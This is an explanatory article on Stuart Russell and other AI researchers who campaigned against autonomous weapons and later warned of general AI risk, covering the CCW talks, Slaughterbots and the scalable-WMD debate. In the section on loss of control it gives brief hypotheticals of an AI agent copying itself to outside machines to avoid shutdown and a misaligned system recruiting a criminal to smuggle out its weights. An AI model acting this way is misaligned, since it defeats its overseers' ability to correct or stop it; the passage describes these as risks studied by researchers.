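# Researchers who campaigned against autonomous weapons and then against general AI risk

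## Autonomous weapons, general AI risk and the two campaigns

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In the 2010s a number of researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) asked governments to ban such weapons. Some of them later warned that AI in general could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. The best known are Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote a standard AI textbook. Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which has organised open letters on both subjects. Bengio and Hinton are pioneers of deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems.

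### What counts as an autonomous weapon

One example of an autonomous weapon is an armed quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors, that searches a town for people who meet certain criteria and attacks the ones it finds. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense, because a pilot on the ground chooses each target and decides whether to fire. As A News explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who launches an autonomous weapon, unlike the pilot, may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

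In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Russell compares an autonomous weapon to a chess program. People write and start the program, but nobody tells it which pieces to take, and it soon reaches positions that no one has seen before. The weapon can likewise choose targets by calculating from what its camera picks up after launch, without self-awareness or malice.

Russell calls this the UN definition, but the UN's own disarmament office, UNODA, says in *What are LAWS?* that states have not agreed on any common definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Agreement is difficult because some weapons are hard to classify. Landmines, which armies have used for a very long time, operate by themselves once somebody has armed them. Missile defence systems also fire on their own, though Russell leaves them out because they target missiles and not people. A loitering munition, a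 drone with a built-in warhead, circles over an area until either a human operator or its own sensors find a target, so whether a given model counts as autonomous can depend on how its owner uses it. UNODA also points out that a weapon can be autonomous without AI, since a fixed trigger is enough. The AI researchers had a narrower worry than the definition suggests, about machines that can find and recognise people.

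### The campaign of 2012 and 2013

Humanitarian organisations started the public campaign, and AI researchers joined it. A small group of specialists had founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and the British organisation Article 36 describes itself, in its *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London*, as the first non-governmental organisation to call for a ban. On 19 October 2012 these two, Human Rights Watch and four other groups met in New York and set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. A month later Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published a 50-page report, *Losing Humanity*. The campaign launched publicly in London in April 2013, coordinated by Human Rights Watch, and called for a treaty to ban the development, production and use of what it called fully autonomous weapons, or killer robots. Several member groups had already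 helped to win bans on antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers (Human Rights Watch, 2013), and they used the methods of those campaigns in this one.

The campaigners' first objection concerned the danger to civilians in war. Human Rights Watch (2012) argued that a robot could not reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, or judge whether the harm an attack would do to civilians outweighed its military advantage. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires both. In a letter to Russell in February 2013, the organisation gave the example of children with toy guns, whom a machine might mistake for fighters. The second objection was that robots lack compassion. An autocrat could turn them on his own population without the risk that they would refuse to shoot, as soldiers might. The third was that nobody might be held responsible for an unlawful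 killing. A court would struggle to blame the commander, who did not pick the victim, or the programmer and the manufacturer, who were nowhere near. Campaigners call this the accountability gap.

The objection about accidental killing weakens as machine vision improves, and American and British diplomats have argued that automated targeting could spare civilians by being more accurate. On accountability, Russell reports that defenders of the weapons say the law already covers the people who launch an attack, through criminal intent and criminal negligence. The objection about compassion does not depend on accuracy, because a weapon with perfect aim would still carry out an order to massacre.

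Human Rights Watch also argued for banning fully autonomous weapons early. In 2012 it said that the weapons did not yet exist and that many experts thought they were 20 to 30 years away, but that states would be harder to dissuade once they had invested in the technology. At the launch in 2013 it added that if one country deployed the weapons, others might feel compelled to abandon their own restraint, and an arms race would follow.

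Governments responded quickly by the standards of disarmament. Two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, the US Department of Defense issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch read it as requiring a human "in the loop" for lethal force for up to ten years, unless senior officials waived the requirement. In May 2013 twenty states spoke on the subject at the UN Human Rights Council. Only the United Kingdom publicly opposed a ban, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning*. By the end of that year the coalition had 48 member organisations in 23 countries and had got the issue onto the agenda of a treaty body in Geneva.

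### The CCW and its consensus rule

That body was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons whose effects are excessively cruel or indiscriminate. It has a framework agreement and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States can add a protocol when a new weapon appears. They added the one on blinding lasers as a preventive measure, and Pakistan cited that precedent in 2013 when it backed a ban on killer robots. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report of November 2026, 128 countries have ratified the convention.

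Those countries decide by consensus, so a single state can block any proposal. They need consensus even on a mandate to negotiate, which means an opponent can keep treaty negotiations from ever starting. The expert group that does the preparatory work follows the same rule, and its United Nations mandate for 2018 required it to adopt even its own report by consensus. A state that dislikes the direction of the talks therefore has several chances to stop them or weaken the wording.

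The rule did not block the proposal in November 2013. The proposal was only for a four-day meeting of experts, and nobody objected, though the campaigners in the room were not sure of that until the chairman brought down the gavel. Governments first met on the subject from 13 to 16 May 2014. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* recorded that the main common ground at that meeting was the idea of meaningful human control, which for the campaigners means that a person, not a machine, decides on each use of lethal force. Governments found it much harder to agree on a treaty than on that phrase. In December 2021 a move to open negotiations failed because Russia, the United States and others opposed it, as A News reported in *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). In November 2026 the member states again extended the talks,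 by two years, without committing to binding rules.

Countries can get round the consensus rule by negotiating elsewhere. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, which an essay for the Carnegie Council gives as one reason why member states cared which forum took up the subject. Russell points to the treaty banning nuclear tests, which the General Assembly adopted in 1996 after it had stalled in a conference that worked by consensus. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions also won their treaties in a separate process. The diplomats answered in 2021 that a ban would achieve little if only countries that make no autonomous weapons joined it. This is a serious problem, and no procedure solves it. Consensus keeps the major military powers in the negotiations but lets any of them block a treaty, and if a majority vote removes that veto, the powers that matter most may refuse to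 sign.

### General AI risk, misuse and loss of control

General AI risk is the risk of catastrophe from broadly capable AI systems, rather than from any single application such as weapons. These systems can write, program, reason about science and carry out tasks on a computer. Much of the concern is that they may lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual tasks, or to superintelligence, which would far exceed them. More than 100 experts, chaired by Bengio, surveyed the dangers in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Its chapters on malicious use cover crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. None is about autonomous weapons, which suggests how separate the two fields can be even when the same person works in both.

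Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system that works as they intend, as when a hacker has one help him break into the controls of a power station. Loss of control is a different danger, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that pursues aims they did not intend. For example, an AI agent running a company's computer network might copy itself to outside machines so that it can go on working after the staff try to switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, based on evidence published before December 2025, judged that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant abilities such as working autonomously.

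Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) draw a similar line in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, based on which actor has the bad intent. In misuse, it is the user. In what they call misalignment, which includes the active kind of loss of control, the AI system itself acts against its developer's wishes. They warn that real cases may mix the two, as when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Their definition of misuse is a little narrower than the one above because it requires the user to act against the developer's intent. It would exclude an army that buys a swarm of armed quadcopters and uses it to kill the people it was built to kill. The broader definition covers this case and is more useful for discussing weapons.

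One objection from 2012 and 2013, that an autocrat could send robots against his own people, concerns misuse. Another, the case of the child with the toy gun, concerns machine error rather than misuse or loss of control. Shah and colleagues would class it under "mistakes" and expect ordinary safety engineering to reduce such errors. The humanitarian campaigners of those years hardly discussed loss of control as AI researchers now use the term.

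The word "control" has two meanings here. Campaigners against killer robots want a person to decide on each use of force, while people who fear a loss of control want to be sure that somebody can still stop the system. A quadcopter that chooses its own victims fails the campaigners' test even if its owner can recall it at any moment and it does exactly what he bought it for. An AI system with no weapon and no part in any war could still escape the control of the people who run it.

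Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that AGI that pursues the wrong aims carries a risk of catastrophe, and so does AGI that faithfully serves its users, because some users will want terrible things. They think research could in principle reduce the first risk without increasing the second, but that many current techniques for making AI do what people want plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. An autonomous weapon is a simple example, because obeying more reliably makes it more dangerous in the wrong hands.

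### The two campaigns by date

The events below run from the first Geneva talks to the most recent of the large public statements. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised several of them, and its list of appeals, *FLI Open Letters*, includes letters on both weapons and general AI.

| Date | Event | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | First CCW talks on autonomous weapons, Geneva | Weapons |
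| January 2015 | FLI open letter on robust and beneficial AI | General AI |
| July 2015 | Open letter from AI and robotics researchers for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons (the 2015 weapons letter) | Weapons |
| August 2017 | Open letter from AI and robotics companies to the CCW | Weapons |
| November 2017 | Letters from AI researchers to the prime ministers of Canada and Australia | Weapons |
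| November 2017 | Premiere of *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny armed drones, at the CCW | Weapons |
| 2018 | FLI's Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge | Weapons |
| March 2023 | FLI open letter for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (the pause letter) | General AI |
| May 2023 | One-sentence statement on extinction risk by the Center for AI Safety (the extinction statement) | General AI |
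| October 2025 | FLI statement against the development of superintelligence under present conditions | General AI |

The two campaigns overlapped, although at a glance the first, on weapons up to 2018, seems to give way to the second, on general AI from 2023. The letter of January 2015 does not fit that sequence because it came six months before the first big appeal on weapons. The weapons campaign also continued after the warnings about general AI began. In November 2026, WFTV quoted Tegmark complaining that states were content to go on talking about the weapons for a fourteenth year.

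The order also depends on the person. Bengio and Hinton campaigned on weapons in 2017 and warned of extinction only in 2023, so the weapons campaign could have led them to the larger fear. Russell and Tegmark were already voicing concerns about AI in general by the time of the 2015 weapons letter, so the campaign cannot have been the origin of those concerns. It may still have given them arguments, practice in dealing with governments, or an early lesson in how a few states can hold up everyone else. They may also have held the two concerns for separate reasons, with neither having much influence on the other.

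## Stuart Russell: from the Geneva weapons talks to the pause letter

Before Stuart Russell joined the campaign against autonomous weapons, he had spent more than ten years on verification for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, working out how to detect secret nuclear tests. He was also an AI insider, and universities in 134 countries use the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, according to a profile in TIME. He describes his campaigning in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2022 article in the journal *Issues in Science and Technology*.

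### An email from Human Rights Watch

In February 2013 Human Rights Watch emailed Stuart Russell to ask him to support a new campaign to ban killer robots. He belonged to its Northern California committee, but the request puzzled him because the organisation had spent four decades investigating atrocities by human beings. He then suggested starting with a professional code of conduct for computer scientists that would include a rule against designing algorithms that can decide to kill people. He assumed that any normal person would agree. Such a code needs no treaty, but it binds only the people who accept it, and an army can hire computer scientists who don't.

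Russell gives another version of his reply in an interview, Zeta Alpha's *Why cheap autonomous weapons shouldn't be conceived*. He recalls telling Human Rights Watch that he did not really agree with its arguments but wanted a ban anyway, because he expected swarms of the weapons to become weapons of mass destruction, with which a few people could kill very many. In the 2022 account, he reaches this argument later, while preparing a talk for 2015. He may have sent more than one message, or misremembered the date of an idea that later became central to him.

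Russell did not object to every military use of AI. He thinks better warning of surprise attacks could be good, and that scientists owe some help to people who are willing to die to protect them. He met senior officers from several countries, and their sense of responsibility for life and death impressed him. He also led a delegation of scientists to the White House.

### The Geneva presentation of April 2015

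In April 2015 Russell spoke as an expert at the second CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, which 90 countries attended. He had to explain what autonomy meant, say whether the weapons were feasible, and weigh the case for and against them.

Russell explained autonomy by comparison with a chess program. In *Robots in war* (2016), written for the World Economic Forum, he described an armed drone with chess software in place of its pilot and the vision system of a self-driving car, so that the software can find its way and recognise targets.

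Mary Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2015), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, records that Russell told the delegates autonomy was easy to define, and that it should be possible to examine a weapon's software or hardware and decide whether it allowed meaningful human control. The first claim turned out to be too hopeful. The definition was clear enough to a computer scientist, but a government that wanted to keep its options open had a reason to prefer another one. At the same meeting the British delegation said that lethal autonomous weapons "do not exist and may never exist". Russell later complained to a committee of the UK Parliament that Britain sets a much higher standard for "autonomous" than other countries do, so its promise never to build such weapons rules out almost nothing.

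Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners spoke of autonomous weapons as 20 to 30 years away, while Russell's colleagues in robotics said 18 months at most. He settled the question by checking whether each part of such a weapon existed.

An autonomous weapon needs a vehicle to carry it, and quadcopters were on sale in sizes from three centimetres to a metre, along with small aeroplanes, boats and self-driving vehicles. It also needs to see, and the software in self-driving cars could already track people and vehicles in video. Mark Gubrud, a campaigner who described the talk in The New Atlantis (2015), noted Russell's claim that machines could recognise faces and a thousand categories of object as well as humans, and in milliseconds. For tactical decisions, there were programs that played multiplayer video games. As for armament, remotely piloted drones already carried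 guided missiles and machine guns.

Russell thinks a weapon is in many ways easier to design than a self-driving car, because the car must not make mistakes, while a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough by military standards. Anyone who wants more certainty can send three. If the three fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. This reasoning applies only when weapons miss or break down, and sending three makes matters worse if they mistake a child for a fighter.

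That difference may explain some of the gap between the estimates. A machine that finds and kills people is much easier to build than one that can judge whether killing them is lawful. Russell wrote in *What if: machines outsmart us all?* (2015) that AI could not yet judge military necessity, identify combatants, or weigh an attack's military value against the harm to civilians. Someone estimating when a robot could do all this had reason to say 20 years.

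Events since then support the shorter estimate, though less clearly than Russell suggests. In 2017 a Turkish manufacturer revealed the Kargu, an armed drone whose later version is about the size of a dinner plate and carries three pounds of explosive. Russell cites a 2021 UN report that Kargus in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters, which he takes to mean that the drones attacked autonomously. The words he quotes do not show whether the drones chose those targets themselves.

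Then he turned to whether countries should want the weapons at all. Some people hope that robot armies will fight each other and spare human soldiers. Russell answers that in that case countries could settle their wars by playing tiddlywinks. He thinks wars end when the death and destruction become unbearable for one side or both, so a war that began between machines would go on to kill people.

He takes more seriously the claim that accurate weapons would protect civilians, but he objects that its supporters assume armies would use autonomous weapons on the same occasions, and against the same people, as they now use soldiers or piloted drones. In the two World Economic Forum articles, he compares this to assuming that armies would fire cruise missiles only where they once threw spears. If the weapons are cheap and risk no soldier's life, commanders may use them more often and in less clear-cut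 situations, and more civilians could die even if each weapon is more accurate. He also finds the claim contradictory, because its supporters say that well-trained soldiers break the laws of war so often that robots would do better, yet they must assume that dictators and terrorists will programme their robots to obey those laws.

Military planners already took the practical objections to autonomous weapons seriously. An enemy might hack the weapons and turn them on their owners, or a false alarm might set off automatic retaliation and a real war.

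### Why he gave up the argument about accidents

Human Rights Watch's example of the children with toy guns had helped to get autonomous weapons onto the CCW's agenda. Russell says that "over time" he came to think the emphasis on such accidents was a strategic mistake. In 2015 and 2016 he was still pointing out that machines could not meet the requirements of the law.

If opponents object that robots hit the wrong people, every advance in machine vision helps the governments that want the weapons. Accuracy also increases the danger that worried Russell most, because a swarm that can reliably tell people apart can kill all the men of fighting age in a city, or everyone of one religion. He says both sides were wrong to concentrate on accuracy, because doing so drew attention away from how the weapons would affect warfare and the balance of power.

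The remaining objection was the moral one, that no machine should decide who dies. Russell collected support for it from unexpected sources. The chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems said in 2016 that handing such decisions to machines was "fundamentally wrong", and the second most senior officer in the US armed forces told Congress in 2017 that he did not think it reasonable. But Russell did not believe that morality alone would persuade the governments that mattered, especially as each distrusts the morality of the others.

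In Geneva, Russell appealed to the self-interest of powerful states. He argued that autonomous weapons would become cheap weapons of mass destruction, available to countries and groups that could never afford an air force, and that this would make powerful states less safe. His model was President Nixon's decision in 1969 to renounce biological weapons. Nixon had accepted that an arms race in such weapons would give many other countries the means to threaten the United States. In 1966, a group of American biologists and chemists had written to President Johnson with a similar warning.

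The comparison with biological weapons is good on the danger of cheap weapons but weaker on what a country gives up. The United States had a huge nuclear arsenal in 1969 and could do without biological weapons. A country that expects autonomous submarines and aircraft to determine the outcome of its next war has much more to lose from a total ban.

### How the delegations reacted

Russell recalls that after the talk he was extremely popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and the British. Cuba and Pakistan had wanted a ban before he arrived. Venezuela is not on Wareham's list of the 58 countries that had publicly stated a view by then, so its ambassador was probably speaking privately. Russell had meant his argument from self-interest for the strongest military powers, but it pleased countries that feared those powers. He suspects that the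 Americans and British thought they needed to stay ahead of any enemy who developed AI weapons.

After his session, according to Wareham, Canada asked how the weapons might fit into deterrence, and Sierra Leone asked how to keep a human in the loop. The Chinese delegation had called the prospect of "cold-blooded killing" by such weapons worrying, and Gubrud heard it mention Russell's and Stephen Hawking's warnings about superintelligent AI. But two days after the talk, the delegation said that nobody knew what the weapons would look like, so it was too early to class them as conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction.

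When a campaigner asked where AI researchers stood, Russell said that the field was working out its position and that silence would put its reputation at risk. The open letter of July 2015 was his idea, GBH (2015) reported, and he worried that robots hunting people could cause a backlash against AI research in general. This argument also appealed to his own profession's self-interest.

### The Terminator and the size limit

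Newspapers often illustrated stories about autonomous weapons with the metal skeleton from the *Terminator* films. Russell complained in Geneva that such a robot would be "embarrassingly slow, inaccurate, and ineffective" compared with what engineers could soon build. He thinks the picture misleads people into believing that the weapons are science fiction and that the danger is a computer that becomes conscious and starts to hate humanity. An autonomous weapon can work without consciousness or hatred, as a chess program does.

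He helped make the film *Slaughterbots* in 2017 partly to replace that picture, and was pleased when stills from it began to appear in the press. But at the film's premiere in Geneva, the Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction, saying such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

By 2019 the talks were making no progress, and repeating the same arguments more loudly seemed pointless. Late that year Max Tegmark invited a small group to his house in Boston. It included supporters and opponents of the weapons, among them AI researchers, diplomats and people with a military background. After a debate that also seemed to be making no progress, they began to consider a limited ban, a treaty that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons and forbid anything smaller.

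Russell found a precedent in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. A Russian engineer had devised a bullet that burst inside the victim, and Russia called a conference because its diplomats feared an arms race. The countries attending agreed to ban exploding projectiles under 400 grams, and Russell says they have kept to the ban, at least roughly, since then. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would remove the small, cheap ones that someone could launch by the million. The major powers could keep their autonomous tanks, submarines and fighter aircraft, and would not have to fear that a rival was building them in secret.

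He thought this better than nothing but far from ideal. Governments would in practice have accepted that machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller and cheaper weapons, and a black market would probably develop. He believes the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple. They even forbid armies from using irritant gases that many police forces may use at home.

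If mass killing by swarms is the main danger, a size limit would prevent most of it. Russell's reluctance suggests that he still relied on the moral principle he had set aside as an argument for diplomats. The limit would also be hard to set. The Kargu-2 carries enough explosive to destroy a vehicle, so a threshold low enough to allow it would permit a weapon that can also hunt people on foot. In *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, Robert Trager replied to Russell's account with a different compromise. He suggested that, since the major powers will not give up the technology, governments could try to stop it from spreading to others.

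### His warnings about AI in general

Russell was asking what would happen if AI succeeded long before anyone wrote to him about killer robots. The first edition of his textbook, in 1995, ended with a section on the question, though it reached no firm conclusion. In *Human Compatible* (2019), his book for general readers, he says that by 2013 he thought it might be the most important question facing humanity. That November he told an audience of mostly retired people at a London art gallery that the arrival of superintelligent AI would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last. The email from Human Rights Watch had come nine months earlier, so he took up both causes in public at about the same time.

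In April 2014 he repeated the warning in an article with Hawking, Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, prompted by the film *Transcendence*. It ran in The Huffington Post and in The Independent, whose headline began with Hawking's name. In the near term, they wrote, armies were considering weapons that choose and kill their own targets. Later AI might transform the economy, and later still machines might improve their own design until they far surpassed people. They wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on whether anyone can control it at all. Russell was therefore drawing something close to the distinction between misuse and loss of control a year before his Geneva talk.

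Russell could still mix the two subjects when he spoke. When the World Economic Forum asked him in 2015 what would happen if machine intelligence escaped its creators' control, his whole answer was about autonomous weapons. *Human Compatible* separates them, covering weapons in the fourth chapter, "Misuses of AI", and the problem of control in the fifth, "Overly Intelligent AI". He describes that problem as keeping power over machines that are more powerful than humans.

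Russell traces the control problem to the way engineers have always defined machine intelligence. They give a machine an objective and call it intelligent if it achieves that objective. His example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Its designers want users to click as often as possible. The software can achieve this by showing people what they like, but it does better by making their views more extreme, because that makes them easier to predict. The designers did not ask for this effect, and a more capable machine with a badly chosen objective could do far more damage. Russell proposes building machines that serve people's own objectives instead.

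This would not do much about the weapons, since an obedient drone will also carry out a massacre. Russell therefore needed both a treaty to restrain the people who use weapons and a new design for machines that might otherwise escape human control. The research centre he founded at Berkeley in 2016 works mainly on making AI systems beneficial to people. He kept the same division in a later essay, *If We Succeed*. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2022), he lists autonomous weapons, cybercrime and disinformation among the worries about existing AI, then turns to a different kind of concern.

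### From the Reith Lectures to New Delhi

In 2021 Russell became the first computer scientist to give the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series of four talks, according to his own Center for Human-Compatible AI (2021). In the opening lecture he asked whether people were right to fear AI, and BBC Radio 4 said he would examine how films had portrayed it. An opinion piece on autonomous weapons in Common Dreams (2022) mentioned the lectures a few weeks later.

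In February 2023 Russell published a comment in the journal *Nature* on AI weapons and the war in Ukraine, and the next month he signed the pause letter. Sharma (2025) quotes him telling the World Economic Forum that people had misunderstood the letter as a ban on AI research. In his view, a powerful technology had arrived before any regulation, and because governments move slowly, a pause on more powerful models would give them time to write rules.

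The speed of progress had made him more pessimistic. He told TIME that general-purpose AI now seemed much more likely to arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe. Yet on balance he felt more hopeful than he had ten years earlier, because the letter and similar warnings had made governments willing to listen. In *Human Compatible* he had joked that if aliens announced they would arrive in 30 to 50 years, humanity would reply with an out-of-office message. At the end of March 2023, he said, "humanity returned to the office". In July he testified to the US Senate at a hearing on the oversight of AI.

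Russell signed FLI's statement on superintelligence in October 2025, and by February 2026 he was blunter. At a summit in New Delhi that month, he accused governments of letting private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on earth, which he called a "total dereliction of duty". *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) also reports his view that the heads of the main AI companies would like to disarm but cannot do so alone. Russell said he had come to the summit because it helps if each government understands the issue.

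### What he took from one campaign to the other

His methods carried over most plainly. On weapons he gave talks, spoke to journalists, briefed officials and promoted open letters, and he did much the same on general AI. He also kept returning to an idea from his first reply to Human Rights Watch, that the people who build a technology should set limits on it. In 2022, while starting a task force on autonomous weapons at the main professional society for computer scientists, he told colleagues that doing nothing amounted to a vote for further development. His decade of work on the test ban may also have helped, since he had learned to ask how an inspector could check compliance. In Geneva he proposed examining a weapon's software.

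Russell was trying to persuade governments on both subjects, and the weapons talks had taught him what to expect. In 2022 he wrote that the merits of an argument play "at best a secondary role" in arms control. The Future of Life Institute was more hopeful, and its podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021) listed the governance of autonomous weapons as a way to set norms for AI worldwide. But the talks had produced no treaty by the time Russell signed the pause letter.

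Russell seems to have brought at least as many arguments to the weapons debate as he took from it. He told the public the same thing about Hollywood's robots when discussing weapons and when discussing AI in general. In a 2019 *New York Times* article that The Lowdown Blog (2019) reposted, he wrote that the danger was machines that make better decisions than people, not robots that become conscious and hate them. His way of judging the weapons also predated the campaign. The textbook had asked what would happen if AI researchers got what they wanted. According to Gubrud's report in The New Atlantis, Russell criticised the delegates in Geneva for discussing only the next few years and told them to ask where the arms race would end. He then gave them a reason drawn from his worries about AI in general, asking whether people should begin by arming artificial intelligence if they might one day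 be unable to control it.

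## The claim that autonomous weapons are scalable weapons of mass destruction

Russell's appeal to the self-interest of powerful states depended on the claim that autonomous weapons would become cheap weapons of mass destruction (WMDs). Other campaigners also spoke of mass destruction in 2015, but for different reasons. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an essay on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, came out a week after that July's open letter. It warned of arms races, hijacked weapons and unpredictable wars between machines, but did not mention price or how few people it might take to launch an attack. Any weapon can play a part in a war that gets out of control, but Russell meant that a few people with enough autonomous weapons could kill a million others.

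### The argument and its definition of a WMD

The argument has two premises:

- Nobody has to supervise an autonomous weapon after launch, so the size of an attack does not depend on how many people are available to control the weapons.
- Manufacturers can make small autonomous weapons cheaply and in very large numbers.

Campaigners call autonomous weapons scalable because the death toll can grow without a matching growth in the number of people operating them, so a few people could kill very many. An army flying a thousand remotely piloted drones at once needs about a thousand pilots, and one flying ten thousand needs about ten thousand. If the drones are autonomous, the same small team can launch either number.

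Early in 2018 Russell defended this argument in an article with Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). A blog post, *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), quotes much of it. The four called scalability an "inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". That is right about launching the weapons, but to kill people with them, someone also has to build and pay for them, and they have to reach people who may be hiding or whose government may be shooting the weapons down. Most of the dispute has been about these further steps.

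Whether autonomous weapons are WMDs also depends on the definition. Governments usually use the term for nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded FLI with Tegmark, proposed a different test in a 2020 essay that also argued for the ban on other grounds. By his definition, a weapon is a WMD if one person using it can directly kill many people with very little organisational support. Guns, tanks and aircraft fail this test because the number of deaths rises roughly in line with the number of people doing the killing. Drones that each kill only one person can pass it if a single operator can launch enough of them.

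Aguirre presumably means the organisation needed to use the weapon rather than make it, since making a nuclear bomb takes a large industry. A swarm of 100,000 drones would need a factory too. His definition therefore doesn't settle who could obtain the weapons, which became one of the main points of disagreement.

Russell thinks small autonomous weapons may be even worse for security than other WMDs. An attacker could kill people selected by sex, age or religion, then move into buildings that were undamaged and uncontaminated by radiation. Everyone would recognise the first use of a nuclear weapon as a calamity, but a war fought with swarms could grow from ten deaths to a thousand and then to a hundred thousand without crossing a clear threshold. Other countries would find it hard to say when they should step in.

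Aguirre admits that being able to choose victims has some advantages. A more responsible government could attack only soldiers, or only the leaders of a violent group, and could program the weapons never to attack children or the wounded. But he thinks this would make people more willing to use them, since someone unwilling to kill everyone in a city might agree to kill the people there he has learned to hate.

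### Aguirre's cost example

Aguirre assumed that a mass-produced weapon would cost $100. He doubled this to $200 to allow for delivery and assumed that half of the weapons would succeed. An attacker would then need two weapons for each death, costing $400. Killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 weapons and $40 million.

Aguirre compared the drones with a nuclear strike. By his figures, a country spends billions of dollars developing nuclear weapons and then tens to hundreds of millions on each warhead. He cited an estimate that a 100-kiloton warhead would kill about 200,000 people in the centre of San Francisco. If that warhead cost 80 million dollars, each death would cost 400 dollars, the same as with the drones. He concluded that the drones would be about as cost-effective as the bomb to make and use, and much cheaper to develop.

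These are an advocate's assumptions, since Aguirre had no real weapon of this kind whose price or success rate he could look up. The success rate matters especially, because it has to account for everything the victims and their government do to protect themselves. If one weapon in a hundred succeeded, each death would cost 20,000 dollars, and killing 100,000 people would take ten million weapons and 2 billion dollars. Aguirre also used the same rate for the whole attack. The last weapons would probably do worse than the first, because by then people would have run indoors, which they have no chance to do when a nuclear bomb explodes.

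### Slaughterbots

Millions of people had already seen the argument dramatized in *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film from 2017. Russell had the idea for the film, and FLI commissioned and paid for it. Space Digital, a British effects company, wrote and produced it, according to MediaCityUK's *Space Digital produces US hit short film ‘Slaughterbots’*. The film's director, Stewart Sugg, recalls in *MOST POPULAR*, on his website, that earlier discussions with governments had been academic and dry, and that the film was a chance to make some noise.

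The film has two storylines. In one, the head of an arms company gives a TED-style talk advertising a tiny quadcopter that can pick out particular people and kill them. In the other, which looks like news and amateur footage, somebody uses such drones to murder members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. Russell appears at the end to ask viewers to support a ban. He describes the attacks as unattributed, while Sugg says terrorists control the drones. The difference matters because much of the criticism concerned what terrorists could really do.

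The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hosted the film's first showing in Geneva in November 2017, as Sugg notes in *VIRAL SHORT*. It provoked debate among the diplomats, and the Russian ambassador dismissed it as science fiction, but the talks ended inconclusively. The public paid far more attention. The film had 400,000 views on YouTube soon after its release and more than 70 million across several platforms by the end of 2018, according to *Drone Swarms*, a study that the US government published. CNN called it the most nightmarish film of the year. Many of Russell's colleagues thought the arms dealer's presentation was real.

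Some people accused the film-makers of scaremongering. Steve Wright, a politics lecturer at Leeds Beckett University who belonged to a group that campaigned to control armed robots, defended the film in The Conversation as a wake-up call. *Drone Swarms* quotes Russell's explanation that autonomous weapons automatically turn into WMDs "because you can launch as many as you want". FLI made a sequel before the 2021 Geneva conference, and Russell joined a panel discussion about it, according to his research centre, CHAI (2021).

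### Paul Scharre's four assumptions and the reply

The film's best-known critic was Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. In December 2017 he wrote an article for IEEE Spectrum, and his think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), posted the article's opening online as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He thought the film was excellent propaganda but a very poor argument for a ban.

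Scharre agreed that the technology existed, but he thought the film relied on four other assumptions that were questionable at best: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that there would be no effective defence, that governments would be unable to keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists would be capable of large coordinated attacks. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an article against a ban, quotes these assumptions in full. Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark replied to Scharre in their 2018 article.

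The four pointed out that the Switchblade, a small American drone for killing soldiers, was already in mass production. Its operator guided it over a radio link, but the Pentagon was funding research on drones that could keep working when the link failed. The US military had also released 103 tiny unarmed drones from fighter aircraft in 2016, and the four doubted that anyone would need so many flying together just for reconnaissance. They expected armies to buy far more of these weapons once one operator could send out thousands.

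This is a good answer to Scharre's assumption as he worded it, because no government has to set out to build a WMD. Armies might buy the drones to fight other armies, and somebody could later use them against civilians. But in 2018 an increase from hundreds of drones to hundreds of thousands was still a forecast.

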